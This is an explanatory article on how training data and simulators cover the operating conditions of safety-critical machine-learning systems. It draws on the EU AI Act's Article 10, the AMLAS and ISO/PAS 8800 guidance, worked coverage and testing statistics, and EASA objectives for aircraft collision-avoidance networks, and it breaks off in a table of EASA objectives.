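# Training data and simulators for safety-critical machine learning: covering the foreseeable operating conditions

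## What it means for data to cover the operating conditions

In machine learning, developers typically collect inputs paired with the right answers and fit a model to these examples instead of writing rules. Engineers now build such models into safety-critical systems, whose failure can injure people or cause other grave harm, such as aircraft, reactors, medical devices and road vehicles. The examples are called training data and can come from records of past operation, the running system, or a simulator, which is software that imitates the system and its surroundings. Nobody has checked what a model will do under a condition that none of its examples contain, so developers, customers and regulators ask whether the data "cover" the conditions that the system will meet. Coverage involves several requirements, and meeting one can cause the data to fail another.

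### How a component takes its behaviour from data

A driverless train might use a camera and a machine learning model to spot obstacles on the track. To train the model, developers gather images, and people mark the obstacles in each one. The model is usually a neural network, in effect a very long formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A training program runs the images through the formula, compares the outputs with the marked answers, and computes the total error, called the loss. It then adjusts the numbers slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this many times. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies study, cautions that training rarely brings the loss to zero, and that even zero loss on the training images would guarantee nothing about the model's performance on images taken later.

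Some components instead learn by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. The program tries an action, receives a score and adjusts to favor actions that score well. Because early attempts go badly, developers usually start the training in a simulator, which then supplies all the early examples.

In an ordinary engineering project, each part has a written specification. For a learned part, the training examples are the specification, as the National Academies observe, so nobody writes down what an obstacle is, for example. This specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible combination of inputs. *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021), a paper on software testing from NIST, the US standards institute, similarly describes the training data as "programming" the system. For inputs that fall between known examples,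 safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, which means that an image halfway between two familiar ones will get an answer halfway between theirs. Some algorithms make smoothness hard to achieve. The assumption doesn't cover inputs outside the range of the examples, and the National Academies committee concludes that nobody can trust a learned model there.

Developers usually check a model by setting aside some of the images before training and counting how many of them it gets right afterwards. This measures performance only under the conditions in which the images were collected. If a film crew recorded one railway line between May and September, the training and test images all show summer conditions. A 99% score on those test images would not measure how the model performs in snow, and collecting ten times as many summer images would only make the score more precise.

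A model can also score well by relying on features that only happen to accompany the right answer in its data. The National Academies mention a classifier that distinguished bears from dogs by the snow in the background. A test set from the same source has the same pattern of snow, so testing on it cannot reveal the problem. Similarly, a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital can pass its tests there and do worse at a veterans' hospital, where patients have a different mix of illnesses.

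### Operating conditions and the list of them

The operating conditions are the states of the system and its surroundings in which the component has to work, including faults and emergencies. For the train camera, they include fog, low sun, a cracked lens, a dead headlight and a person on the track. The operational design domain (ODD) is the written list of conditions, with their ranges, in which a system is designed to operate. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) quotes the standard definition, which comes from road-vehicle automation. The conditions in that definition include the environment, the geography, the time of day and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features.

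An ODD is partly a choice, and whoever defines it can make the coverage problem smaller by narrowing it, for instance by excluding operation at night. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, Frueh (2025) reports a remark by George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, that safety engineers restrict the domain to reach a given level of safety, while machine-learning researchers aim for a model that works in every environment.

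A foreseeable condition is one that competent people could have identified beforehand, however rare it is and whether or not it appears in any record. A cow on the track at night in a snowstorm may not appear in any archive, but anyone who runs trains through farmland could have named it. Both the ODD and the data can miss such a condition. *What Did I Learn?* (2025), a paper on route planners for vehicles, describes two measures from earlier work. The first is the share of the ODD that the recorded driving scenarios cover. The second is the share of the recorded driving that fits the catalogue of scenarios, and recordings that fit no entry show that the catalogue is incomplete. The paper adapts the first measure to assess how many road situations a planner's training data contain. A coverage gap exists when a condition lies within the intended use but the data contain too few examples of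 it, or none.

### What each kind of data can contain

Historical data include only what happened and what somebody chose to record. Operators work to keep plant and vehicles away from danger, so the archive of a well-run system contains little data on dangerous conditions, where a safety engineer would want plenty. The recordings may also predate the present sensors.

Live data come from the running system, so they reflect its current sensors, wear and surroundings, and new phenomena appear in them first. However, they are available only once the system is running, they are usually unlabeled, and nobody can responsibly cause an emergency to record data from it.

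Simulated data can include emergencies. A simulator can put a child on the track ten thousand times, in any weather, and label each example correctly and automatically because the program placed the child there. But it cannot produce an effect that its builders left out. If they modelled snow as white ground and did not include snow sticking to lenses, none of the simulated winter images will show the view through an obscured lens.

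A simulator's fidelity is how accurately it reproduces stated properties of the real system. The properties need stating because a simulator may reproduce braking distances to the metre but get the glare of wet rails badly wrong. Validation is the comparison of the simulator's output with measurements from the real system. (Safety engineers also use the word for checking that a whole product serves its purpose.) Qualification is a documented judgement, by the simulator's user or a regulator, that the simulator is good enough for one stated use. That judgement depends on the context of use, meaning the specific question the output will help to answer and how much will depend on the answer. The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulation and in the corresponding real situation.

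Developers most want simulated data for conditions they have never measured, but validating a simulator requires measurements. They can compare the simulator with reality in similar conditions and argue that the agreement also holds in the unmeasured ones. Whoever qualifies the simulator has to judge that argument too.

### Completeness against representativeness

Coverage has two parts, completeness and representativeness. A data set is complete if it includes data for every relevant region or combination of conditions in the operational design domain (ODD). It is representative if the data occur in the proportions prescribed for the ODD, which are normally those expected in service.

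Counting what is complete takes some preparation. Raw pixels are no help, because in data with so many dimensions every image lies far from every other, as the National Academies point out. Engineers therefore count in terms of the listed conditions. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, cut the range of each condition into bins, form every combination of bins, and strike out the combinations that provably cannot occur or do not matter for safety. Then

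coverage = (remaining combinations with at least one data point) ÷ (all remaining combinations),

and the set is complete only when this ratio equals 1.

A wide bin can count as covered despite a gap inside it, but narrowing the bins multiplies their number. Wiesbrock's rule is to stop splitting a bin when the component is about equally likely to fail anywhere within it, though he concedes that hardly anyone can do this systematically with realistic means. Stefani and colleagues stress that a covered bin shows only that someone exercised that region and is no evidence that the component behaves correctly there, which limits what even a perfect coverage ratio can show.

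An example of Wiesbrock's shows how unrepresentative data can distort a measurement of accuracy. A program that tells dogs from cats recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Two careful testers measure its overall accuracy. One uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and gets 94%, while the other uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and gets 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a German customer would experience 90.7% accuracy. Either tester could have calculated that figure by weighting the results for cats and dogs by the real ratio.

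Suppose one in 100,000 images from a train's camera shows a person on the track in fog. A million images in true proportions contain about ten of these, which is few to learn from and far too few to estimate an error rate. Collecting 5,000 in normal operation would take 500 million images, so the developers stage or simulate the scene and add 4,990 images to the original million. The 5,000 examples then make up about 0.5% of the set, some 500 times their share in service. A model fitted to this set will tend to detect people in fog too often, and its average accuracy over the set no longer estimates its accuracy in service.

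Selecting tests to spread them evenly over combinations has the same side effect. In the pet example, it would pick about as many long-snouted cats as short-snouted ones, regardless of how common each is in Germany. Wiesbrock reports that in his own experiments on a simple case, even rough statistical models of the ODD did significantly better than combinatorial selection. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) proposes a loop in which developers check the proportions first, add data where they are off, and only then look for missing combinations. It argues that adding data would invalidate an earlier completeness check. This order is debatable, because if one example is enough to cover a combination, adding data cannot undo that coverage, while every example added to fill a gap does change the proportions. Developers have to repeat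 the checks whichever one they do first.

The conflict eases when developers use different data for training, testing and calibration. They can train on a data set rich in dangerous states. They can also test on one if they calculate the error rate for each condition separately, then weight each rate by how often that condition really occurs. Calibration means adjusting a model's stated confidence so that answers it rates at 99% are right 99% of the time. According to the National Academies, this takes comparatively little data, but the data should match conditions in service as closely as possible. All of this requires knowing the real frequencies, and estimates for rare states are often guesses. Statistics such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence measure how far a data set departs from the real frequencies but cannot supply them.

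### Why testers settle for pairs

Completeness is also hard to achieve because the number of combinations grows quickly. If we describe the train's surroundings by ten conditions (visibility, rain, light, speed and so on) and divide each into five values, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, full combinations, and an eleventh condition would multiply that by five. Nobody films that many distinct situations, so testers often require only that every pair of values from different conditions occur together somewhere in the data. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, each with 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, which makes 1,125 pairs of values to cover.

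Kuhn and colleagues give the general formula as C(n, t) × vᵗ for n conditions with v values each, taken t at a time, where C(n, t) is the number of ways to pick t conditions out of n. A single record of all ten conditions contains 45 pairs, so a few well-chosen records can cover many pairs. The last column below is a lower bound, and real sets need somewhat more.

| Conditions taken together | Combinations of values | Records needed, at the very least |
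|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 |
| 2 | 1,125 | 25 |
| 3 | 15,000 | 125 |
| 4 | 131,250 | 625 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 |

The case for stopping at pairs rests on studies, cited by Kuhn and colleagues, in which one or two parameters caused most software failures and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. In a 2012 talk, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, Kuhn describes a two-parameter failure that occurred only when an altitude setting of 0 metres coincided with a flow below 2.2 litres a minute. Tests that varied one setting at a time could have missed it.

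It is less clear how far this applies to learned components, because the failure studies concern conventional programs. Testers of those programs can also measure the share of the code that their tests execute, but this is of little use for a neural network, which runs much the same code on every input. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, question what perfect code coverage would reveal about rare inputs, and cite road accidents in which several factors coincided. In one, a camera missed a white truck against a bright sky. In another, rain, the shifting angle of the car and the direction of the sun together defeated the sensors. A data set that contains every pair of such factors can still lack a combination of three. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, have nonetheless applied the count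 of combinations to machine-learning data, to help predict how a model trained on one data set will perform on another.

A coverage percentage means little without its definition. Kuhn and colleagues work through four tests of a system with four on-off settings. Each of the six pairs of settings has four possible combinations of values, which makes 24 in total, and the tests contain 19 of them, or 79%. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, a NIST web page by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, applies a stricter measure to the same four tests, counting only the pairs of settings for which all four combinations appear. Two of the six pairs meet that standard, so coverage is 33%.

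The web page also describes 7,489 tests that engineers wrote for spacecraft software with 82 settings, using careful judgement but without combinations in mind. For 82% of the pairs of settings, the tests included every pair of values. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* reports that only about 6% of all value pairs were untested. It also reports that an open-source test set for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, covered fewer than half of the value pairs for its own settings. Good judgement gave the spacecraft tests high coverage, but the TLS result is a reason to measure coverage anyway.

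### Conditions missing from the records

The number of possible combinations of conditions limits how complete a data set can be, and so does the length of time that historical records cover. Suppose a condition arises at random, on average once in 10,000 hours, and an operator has 5,000 hours of records. The expected number of occurrences in the records is 0.5. If occurrences are independent, the chance of finding none is e⁻⁰·⁵, or about 61%. The chance of finding exactly one is about 30%, and one example is very little to train on.

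Real systems have many rare conditions. With ten independent conditions of this frequency, the operator should expect about six to be missing from the data, and the chance that all ten appear is below one in 10,000. Reducing the risk of missing one particular condition to 5% takes about 30,000 hours. The risk is higher if the condition comes in bursts, as bad weather does, because the same average rate then leaves longer gaps between bursts.

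A condition's absence from the archive is also weak evidence that it is rare. After 5,000 hours without an occurrence, the operator can say with 95% confidence only that the condition happens less often than about once in 1,700 hours. This is why the definition of a foreseeable condition does not depend on the archive.

### What a run without failures can prove

The same mathematics governs testing. Let p be the chance of failure in one trial. The chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs n large enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

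n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation holds for small p, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is then close to −p.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this to driverless cars. Its benchmark was the US road-death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Three divided by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. Even in this best case, a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. To estimate a death rate of this size to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 deaths had occurred, which would take 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. Reported injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so the same test for injuries would need only a few million miles without one.

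Specialists have since criticized the calculation. In a mailing-list exchange with Ladkin (2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*), Phil Koopman called the study dated and pointed to later work on the limits of such calculations. Ladkin complained that it ignored two predecessors in aerospace from almost 25 years earlier. The calculation's most important assumption for data coverage is that test miles resemble service miles. If all 275 million were driven on dry roads in daylight, they would support no claim about ice. The formula also treats the software as fixed, although developers keep changing it. An overall rate can also conceal a specific weakness. A flaw that caused an average of one death per 200 million miles would account for less than half of the benchmark rate, and would have about a one-in-four chance of causing no deaths in the 275 million test miles.

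The National Academies describe a much wider gap. An error rate of 5% counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, while safety standards allow for critical subsystems with failure rates below one in a billion. The comparison is loose because an error on one image and the failure of a subsystem are different units. Still, by the 3/p rule, demonstrating a failure rate below one in a billion would take three billion trials without a failure. The committee considers the gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone, and wants designers of the surrounding system to assume that its perception will often be uncertain.

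### Gathering data for the environment, and novelty

Much training data comes from whatever source was convenient. According to Frueh, Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University and a member of the committee, objects that firms often collect it as a side effect of ordinary business, without regard to the setting where the system will work. He wants data collection to target the actual environment from the start, including its full range of weather and lighting.

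In the National Academies' procedure for covering the operating conditions, designers first divide the operating environment into a catalogue of scenarios. For each scenario and each learned component, they then specify how much data to collect and what variation it must include. They estimate the amount by collecting a first batch, plotting accuracy against the quantity of data, and extending the curve to the accuracy they need. They set stricter targets for scenarios in which errors do more harm, so that training does not improve accuracy in common situations by making more mistakes in rare ones. A separate team specifies and collects the test data. If several teams independently draw up largely the same requirements, the committee considers this an important sign that the requirements are sound.

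The procedure is sensible but still mostly a proposal. The committee calls it promising, but the first research gap on the National Academies' list is the lack of good tools for specifying data requirements and collecting data to meet them. Agreement between teams may also be weaker evidence than it looks, since people with the same schooling tend to overlook the same things.

A catalogue of operating conditions cannot include those that nobody has thought of. The National Academies committee uses the term "open world" for an environment in which new objects, vehicles or diseases keep appearing even while the system stays within its listed conditions. Designers can add out-of-distribution detection, which checks during operation for inputs unlike the training data. Collecting examples for such a detector is paradoxical, the committee notes, because developers who have examples of a novelty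 will usually train on them, so it is no longer novel. Developers can hold some examples back and count how many the detector catches. But this count is a reliable guide to later performance only if future novelties resemble the known ones, which no one can test before deployment.

A detector that uses a network's internal values to identify unfamiliar objects can miss some of them, because the network learns to represent only the differences that its training task required. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones in some other respect, its internal values can be much the same as those for a familiar object, and the detector does not flag it. The committee leaves open whether anyone can estimate how many kinds of object are absent from a data set.

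It recommends continuing to look for novelties after deployment. Dietterich calls this an "outer loop", in which people and software detect a novelty, collect data on it, retrain the component and validate it again. Each cycle starts when the deployed system encounters something its data did not cover.

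## How law and assurance guidance word the data requirement

In the European Union, coverage is also a legal matter. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, places most of its product duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many safety components. Article 10 sets the data requirements for these systems in general terms, because it has to apply to products as different as insulin pumps and lifts. Developers therefore have to turn those terms into requirements that an inspector can check. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, is one way to do this.

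### The clauses of Article 10

The central sentence concerns the data sets for training, validation and testing. They must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, which includes amendments up to July 2026. (Validation data here are the examples on which developers tune and compare models. The term has nothing to do with validating a simulator.)

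The Act defines none of these adjectives. The phrase "to the best extent possible" applies only to errors and completeness, so a provider, the company that puts the system on the market, can argue that it could not collect examples of a rare condition. It cannot make that argument for data in the wrong proportions, although "sufficiently" leaves some room there too. This is odd for safety-critical systems, because data that lacks emergencies is incomplete, and the completeness requirement has the weaker wording.

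"Complete" is also ambiguous. In data management it often means that no values are missing from the records, so a set of summer images with every field filled in would count as complete. The reference to the intended purpose counts against this reading, because the Act's definition of that purpose includes the conditions of use. If a provider sells a camera for use all year, its data need to include winter images. But the provider writes the statement of purpose and can narrow it, much as a designer can narrow an ODD. A separate provision, Article 9 on risk management, covers foreseeable misuse.

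Paragraph 4 requires data sets to take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting. A pedestrian detector trained in Seville and sold in Oulu could fail because of snow (geography), different habits of waiting at the kerb (behaviour), or being mounted on a bus instead of a car (function). According to the European Commission's *Article 42* page, the law presumes that a system meets paragraph 4 if the provider has trained and tested it on data "reflecting" its intended setting. This presumption is nearly circular, because the provider still has to show that the data reflect the setting. It also does not cover the duties on errors and completeness.

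Paragraph 2 lists the practices that providers must have in place. They must assess the quantity and suitability of the data they need, and state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent. They must also identify gaps that prevent compliance with the Act and work out how to address them. Article 10 does not mention simulators, but a provider could naturally explain what a simulator leaves out when stating these assumptions. Another provision lets providers meet the quality criteria with several data sets in combination, which allows the separate training and test sets that ease the conflict between completeness and representativeness.

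### Why "complete" became "complete as far as possible"

Article 10 of the Commission's April 2021 proposal had no such qualifiers and required data sets to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Only an introductory recital tied completeness to the system's intended purpose. The proposal put breaches of Article 10 in its highest band of fines, up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, along with banned uses of AI.

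The main objection was that nobody could comply. People make mistakes when they label millions of images, and even a short list of conditions has more combinations than anyone could collect. The member states' version of December 2022 added "to the best extent possible". The European Parliament's 2023 version instead required data to be "appropriately vetted for errors", as quoted in the law firm Baker Botts's advice on preparing for the Act. The final text took the member states' qualifier and Parliament's "sufficiently representative", and the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties fell to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Another concern was that some techniques protect people's privacy by deliberately adding errors, or noise, to their data. Under a recital in the final Act, the duty should not affect the use of such techniques.

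Critics can object that the change turns a requirement about the data into one about effort. Because what is possible depends on cost and danger, the duty is weakest for emergencies, where data are hardest to get and matter most. Defenders can answer that a rule no provider can meet protects nobody, since regulators would have to choose arbitrarily whom to pursue. They can add that the best possible extent is a demanding standard if inspectors take it literally, because a provider that could have staged or simulated a missing condition has not met it.

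The defenders have the better argument about the 2021 wording, which could not have worked. But the final wording gives inspectors no way to tell a gap that nobody could close from one that the provider found expensive to close. The Commission's plain-language summary of the Article leaves out the qualifiers and describes the data as "relevant, representative, and free of errors". The summary has no legal force, and a provider who relied on it would think the law stricter than it is.

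### Which products the Article binds, and from when

The Act classifies AI systems as high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including safety components in road-traffic management and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Annex I lists existing product laws. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. Among Annex I products, Article 10 applies directly only to those in Section A, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Section B leaves aircraft, road vehicles and trains to their own regulators. Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU AI Act*, lists these sector laws, which also cover motorcycles and farm vehicles.

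*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the July 2026 amendment, postponed the high-risk duties and moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

| System | Source of the data duty | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as road-traffic management | Article 10 | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices, toys, lifts and other Section A products | Article 10 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Matching rules that the Commission must add to the machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
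| Aircraft, road vehicles, trains | Sector law | No date in the Act |

Article 10 would therefore apply to an insulin pump with a learned controller but not to a collision-avoidance system in an airliner. For the sectors in the last row, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes detailed rules, which is a looser obligation than applying them. Those sectors also have their own texts, including the EU aviation regulator's objectives for learned components and the UN and EU rules on driving simulators.

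The direct duty could shrink further. The amendment requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where it will limit requirements, including Article 10, because a Section A product law already gives equal protection. Under a new definition, software used solely for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes is also not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

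A manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the high-risk duties, until it significantly changes the design. The recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union do not settle whether retraining on new data is such a change. If it is, a manufacturer that finds a coverage gap after that date has a reason not to fix it, because retraining would trigger the high-risk duties.

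### The European standard that does not yet exist

The amendment's recitals attribute the delay partly to late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. The law firm Freshfields also says the standards were not going to be ready in time. In EU product law, a harmonised standard is written by the European standards bodies at the Commission's request. Once the Official Journal has published a reference to it, a product that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Such a standard could set some technical criteria for "sufficiently representative" data.

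The planned standard on data is prEN 18284 ("prEN" marks a draft). StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI* describes its scope as metrics and a methodology for assessing representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. *Artificial Intelligence*, the project page of the German standards institute DIN, gives September 2024 as the start of work and still listed the standard as a project in August 2026. In June 2025, James Davenport, who convenes the working group on data, asked for more input on data-set governance in the slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025).

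In September 2026, Luxembourg's quality portal, Portail Qualité, reported 18 published standards from the European AI committee and 35 under development. None of the major published standards it names is about data-set quality. The closest is a 2024 technical report, which EVS's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024) describes as an overview of existing standards and the links between them. The first major standard written for the Act, EN 18286, covers quality management, which is how a company organises its work. The standards bodies adopted it in July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

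To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025), two European standards bodies, decided that AI standards could skip the final formal vote after a positive consultation. They will address comments from that consultation in the next version, so an early edition may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

The international series ISO/IEC 5259 covers data quality for machine learning. Its second part gives formulas for measuring characteristics such as completeness, balance and representativeness, but leaves the target values to the user. Following it also gives no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. This matters because some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. For AI products, the amended Act allows this only if harmonised standards or Commission specifications cover all the high-risk requirements, so manufacturers cannot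 use this option until such a standard or specification covers data.

### From a hazard to a data requirement

Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) in 2021. It gives guidance on building a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AMLAS has six stages, from defining the component's role to deploying it, and the third covers data.

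In this method, engineers start with a hazard and write a safety requirement for the whole system. They assign part of that requirement to the learned component and restate it as something measurable in the component's output. They write data requirements only after this step, with a report that justifies each one. They keep a log of how they obtained the data, check the data against the requirements, and explain any shortfall. They also withhold a set of verification data from the people who train the model.

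AMLAS sorts data requirements under four criteria. Relevance is how well the data match the setting in which the component will work, and completeness is how fully they span the measurable dimensions of that setting. Accuracy is how correct the measurements and labels are. Balance is how features are distributed within the dataset.

Three of the AMLAS data criteria correspond fairly closely to Article 10 of the AI Act. Relevance covers both "relevant" and the paragraph on setting, completeness matches "complete" in the stronger sense, and accuracy matches "free of errors". The fourth, balance, is a poor match for "representative". AMLAS lets a developer over-represent children at night if there is a sound justification, but that data set alone might fail a strict reading of the Act. Because the Act allows data sets to meet the requirement in combination, the developer could comply by also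 keeping a test set in the proportions found in service.

### A pedestrian crossing worked through

In this example, which uses illustrative figures, a self-driving car travels through a town at up to 50 km/h and uses a camera to detect people at marked crossings. The hazard is that the car hits someone on a crossing, so the system safety requirement is to stop whenever a person is on the crossing or about to step onto it.

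At 50 km/h the car covers 13.9 metres a second. If it takes half a second to react and then slows by 3.5 metres per second every second, a cautious figure for a wet road, the stopping distance is

13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² ÷ (2 × 3.5) ≈ 7 + 28 = 35 metres.

The detector must therefore report the person before the car is within 35 metres. If the camera can first make out a person at 50 metres and takes ten pictures a second, the detector has about eleven pictures to work with. The engineers require that, under every listed condition, the detector miss no more than one person in 1,000 by the 35-metre point.

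They then list the conditions: four kinds of light (day, dusk, lit night, low sun), three of weather (dry, rain, fog), three types of person (adult, child, wheelchair user), two degrees of visibility (in full view, partly hidden) and two states of the lens (clean, dirty). That makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 combinations. Thick fog hides a low sun, so they drop the 12 combinations that include both, leaving 132. An "encounter" is one approach to a crossing with a person there, however many pictures the camera takes.

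| Criterion | Data requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Every image shows a marked crossing in the country of sale, through the production camera at its production height. | A log of place, camera and height for each image, and a program that rejects images outside the limits. |
| Completeness | Each of the 132 combinations has at least 200 training encounters, from at least 20 crossings. | A count for every combination, with a written reason and remedy for each shortfall. |
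| Accuracy | Labels omit fewer than one person in 10,000. Each box drawn around a person contains all that is visible and is at most 10% too large in either direction. | A second team labels images of 30,000 people without seeing the first labels, and finds nobody missing. Measurements of the boxes in the same images. |
| Balance | Children make up at least 25% of the people in the training data, although they are about 5% of those at the crossings. | Counts by type of person, and separate error rates for children and adults on test data. |

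The required label accuracy follows from the component's requirement. If the labels omitted one person in 200, the test would never count those people as missed, so it could not confirm a miss rate of one in 1,000. The labels need to be considerably more accurate than the detector. By the 3/p rule, it takes 30,000 correct labels in a row to show that fewer than one in 10,000 is missing. Even then, two labelling teams can overlook the same dark figure at dusk. Staged scenes are more reliable here because whoever staged them knows where everybody stood.

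Suppose the developers count only 12 encounters with a partly hidden child on a foggy night, seen through a dirty lens. They can stage more with a dummy. They can also simulate more, but the relevance requirement as written excludes images that no production camera took, so they would have to rewrite it and add evidence that simulated fog and dirt degrade a picture as real fog and dirt do. Or they can remove foggy nights from the ODD, in which case the car needs a dependable way to recognise fog and stop driving. An assessor can trace any of these decisions back to the hazard, which would not be possible with Article 10's wording alone.

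The chain also omits any condition that is missing from the list. In this example, nobody listed a person who has fallen over on the crossing, so the evidence could fully satisfy all four criteria even if the data contained no examples of one.

### The data-set life cycle for road vehicles

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers safety and AI in road vehicles. It builds on the industry's existing standards for electronic faults and for hazards that arise without any fault. It is a specification, not a law, but it is useful in a sector that Article 10 does not bind directly.

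AMLAS treats data mainly as a stage in an argument about a component, while ISO/PAS 8800 treats a data set more like a part with its own life cycle. Under ISO/PAS 8800, engineers write the data set's requirements, design it, build it, verify it against the requirements and validate it, which means checking that a set that meets its specification also suits the component's safety task. They also do a safety analysis of how a flaw in the set, such as a missing class of road user, could lead to a dangerous output, and they maintain the set after release.

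For the crossing, verification would confirm that each combination has 200 encounters. Validation would check whether the 132 combinations were the right ones, and maintenance would add the case of a fallen pedestrian after someone encountered one. AMLAS also has engineers review their requirements, so the difference is partly one of emphasis. Still, because new conditions keep appearing, it makes sense for the life cycle to continue after release.

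### How much data is sufficient

None of these texts specifies a quantity of data. Article 10 requires an assessment of how much is needed but sets no minimum. AMLAS's own example requirements call for a sufficient range of conditions, and ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the developer to justify the amount. The example's requirement for 200 encounters has the form of an AMLAS requirement, but no step in deriving it from the hazard determines that number.

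Engineers can calculate a minimum amount of test data. Demonstrating a miss rate of at most one in 1,000 at 95% confidence takes 3,000 independent encounters without a miss. If the developers read "every listed condition" as each value separately (all encounters in fog, all encounters with children), each encounter counts towards five values at once, and covering the four kinds of light takes at least 4 × 3,000 = 12,000 encounters. If they read it as every combination of values, they need 132 × 3,000 = 396,000, which is 33 times as many. The requirement's wording supports both readings, but under the first, a detector that regularly misses children in fog could still pass because its average in fog is good.

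No comparable formula exists for training data, because the amount needed depends on the model and on how varied the scenes are. The practical method is the National Academies' extrapolation from a first batch, which estimates the amount only for conditions in that batch.

There are good reasons not to set a minimum quantity of data. A minimum that suited a toy would be far too low for an insulin pump, and any fixed figure would encourage developers to collect that many easy examples. A standard could still require developers to state the failure rate they claim, the conditions to which it applies separately, and how they used these to calculate the amount of test data. According to its published scope, prEN 18284 will provide metrics and a methodology, which might include such a rule, but the scope mentions no thresholds.

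Until something like that exists, whether the data is sufficient depends on who judges it. An outside assessor will usually judge the data for a medical device, and can reject a weak argument. The Act lets providers of safety components for road-traffic management or electricity supply assess themselves, so the same company decides how much data to collect and whether it was enough.

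## Measuring coverage in neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

The AI Act leaves aircraft to aviation law, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets its own expectations for training and test data. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center have tried to meet them for neural networks that compute how a pilot should avoid another aircraft. These networks take only a few numbers as input, so engineers can calculate coverage, but the results still depend on choices that EASA leaves to the developer.

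### From a table to a network

Most airliners carry TCAS II, a system that warns the crew of another aircraft on a collision course and tells them to climb or descend. Its designated successors form a family called ACAS X. The designers of ACAS X did not write its advice as rules. They had a computer divide possible encounters into a grid of states and work out a cost for each piece of advice at each grid point. A collision has a very high cost and a needless alarm a low one. The program starts from the moment when the two aircraft are closest and works backwards:

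cost of an advisory now = immediate cost + average cost of the best advisory in the states that may follow.

The results fill a large table. In flight, the system finds the grid points nearest to the current state, interpolates between them and gives the advisory with the best score.

Such a table grows quickly. A grid with 100 relative altitudes, 32 vertical rates for each of the two aircraft, 60 times to closest approach and nine possible previous advisories has 55,296,000 states. Storing nine costs per state at four bytes each takes about 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for a certified aircraft computer. One more input with 32 values would multiply the size by 32. A neural network trained on the entries can approximate the table with far fewer stored numbers, but its advice can differ from the table's, even at grid points it was trained on.

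VCAS and HCAS are research versions of such networks. VCAS gives vertical advice, such as climb or descend, and has five inputs: relative altitude, the vertical rates of both aircraft, time to closest approach and the previous advisory. HCAS gives turning advice from seven inputs, including the distance, bearing and relative heading of the other aircraft (the intruder).

Aircraft collision avoidance is close to the best case for measuring coverage. Every input has physical limits, so the ODD can be a short list of ranges, which engineers divide into bins that they can count. The table contains an answer for every grid point, so nobody has to label the data. Generating more examples takes only computing time, even for encounters that would be too dangerous to fly.

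The table's answers are only as good as the model of aircraft motion they are based on, though. The network's inputs come from sensors and tracking software, which introduce errors before the data reaches the network. A data set that covers the network's full input range can therefore still omit conditions that matter for the aircraft.

### What EASA asks for

The 2024 issue of EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* sets numbered objectives for systems that assist people or share work with them. For each one, it gives "anticipated means of compliance", examples of the evidence that EASA expects to accept. Four of the objectives directly concern coverage.

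| Objective | What the developer should do | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DA-04 | Write quality requirements for all training, validation and test data, including completeness and representativeness | Required accuracy, resolution and origin for each operating parameter |
| DM-07 | Check the data against those requirements throughout data preparation | Counts of data points in small boxes of the input space; statistical tests of the proportions |
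| DM-08 | Confirm that the ODD and the data sets were appropriate | Test data that cover the whole ODD |
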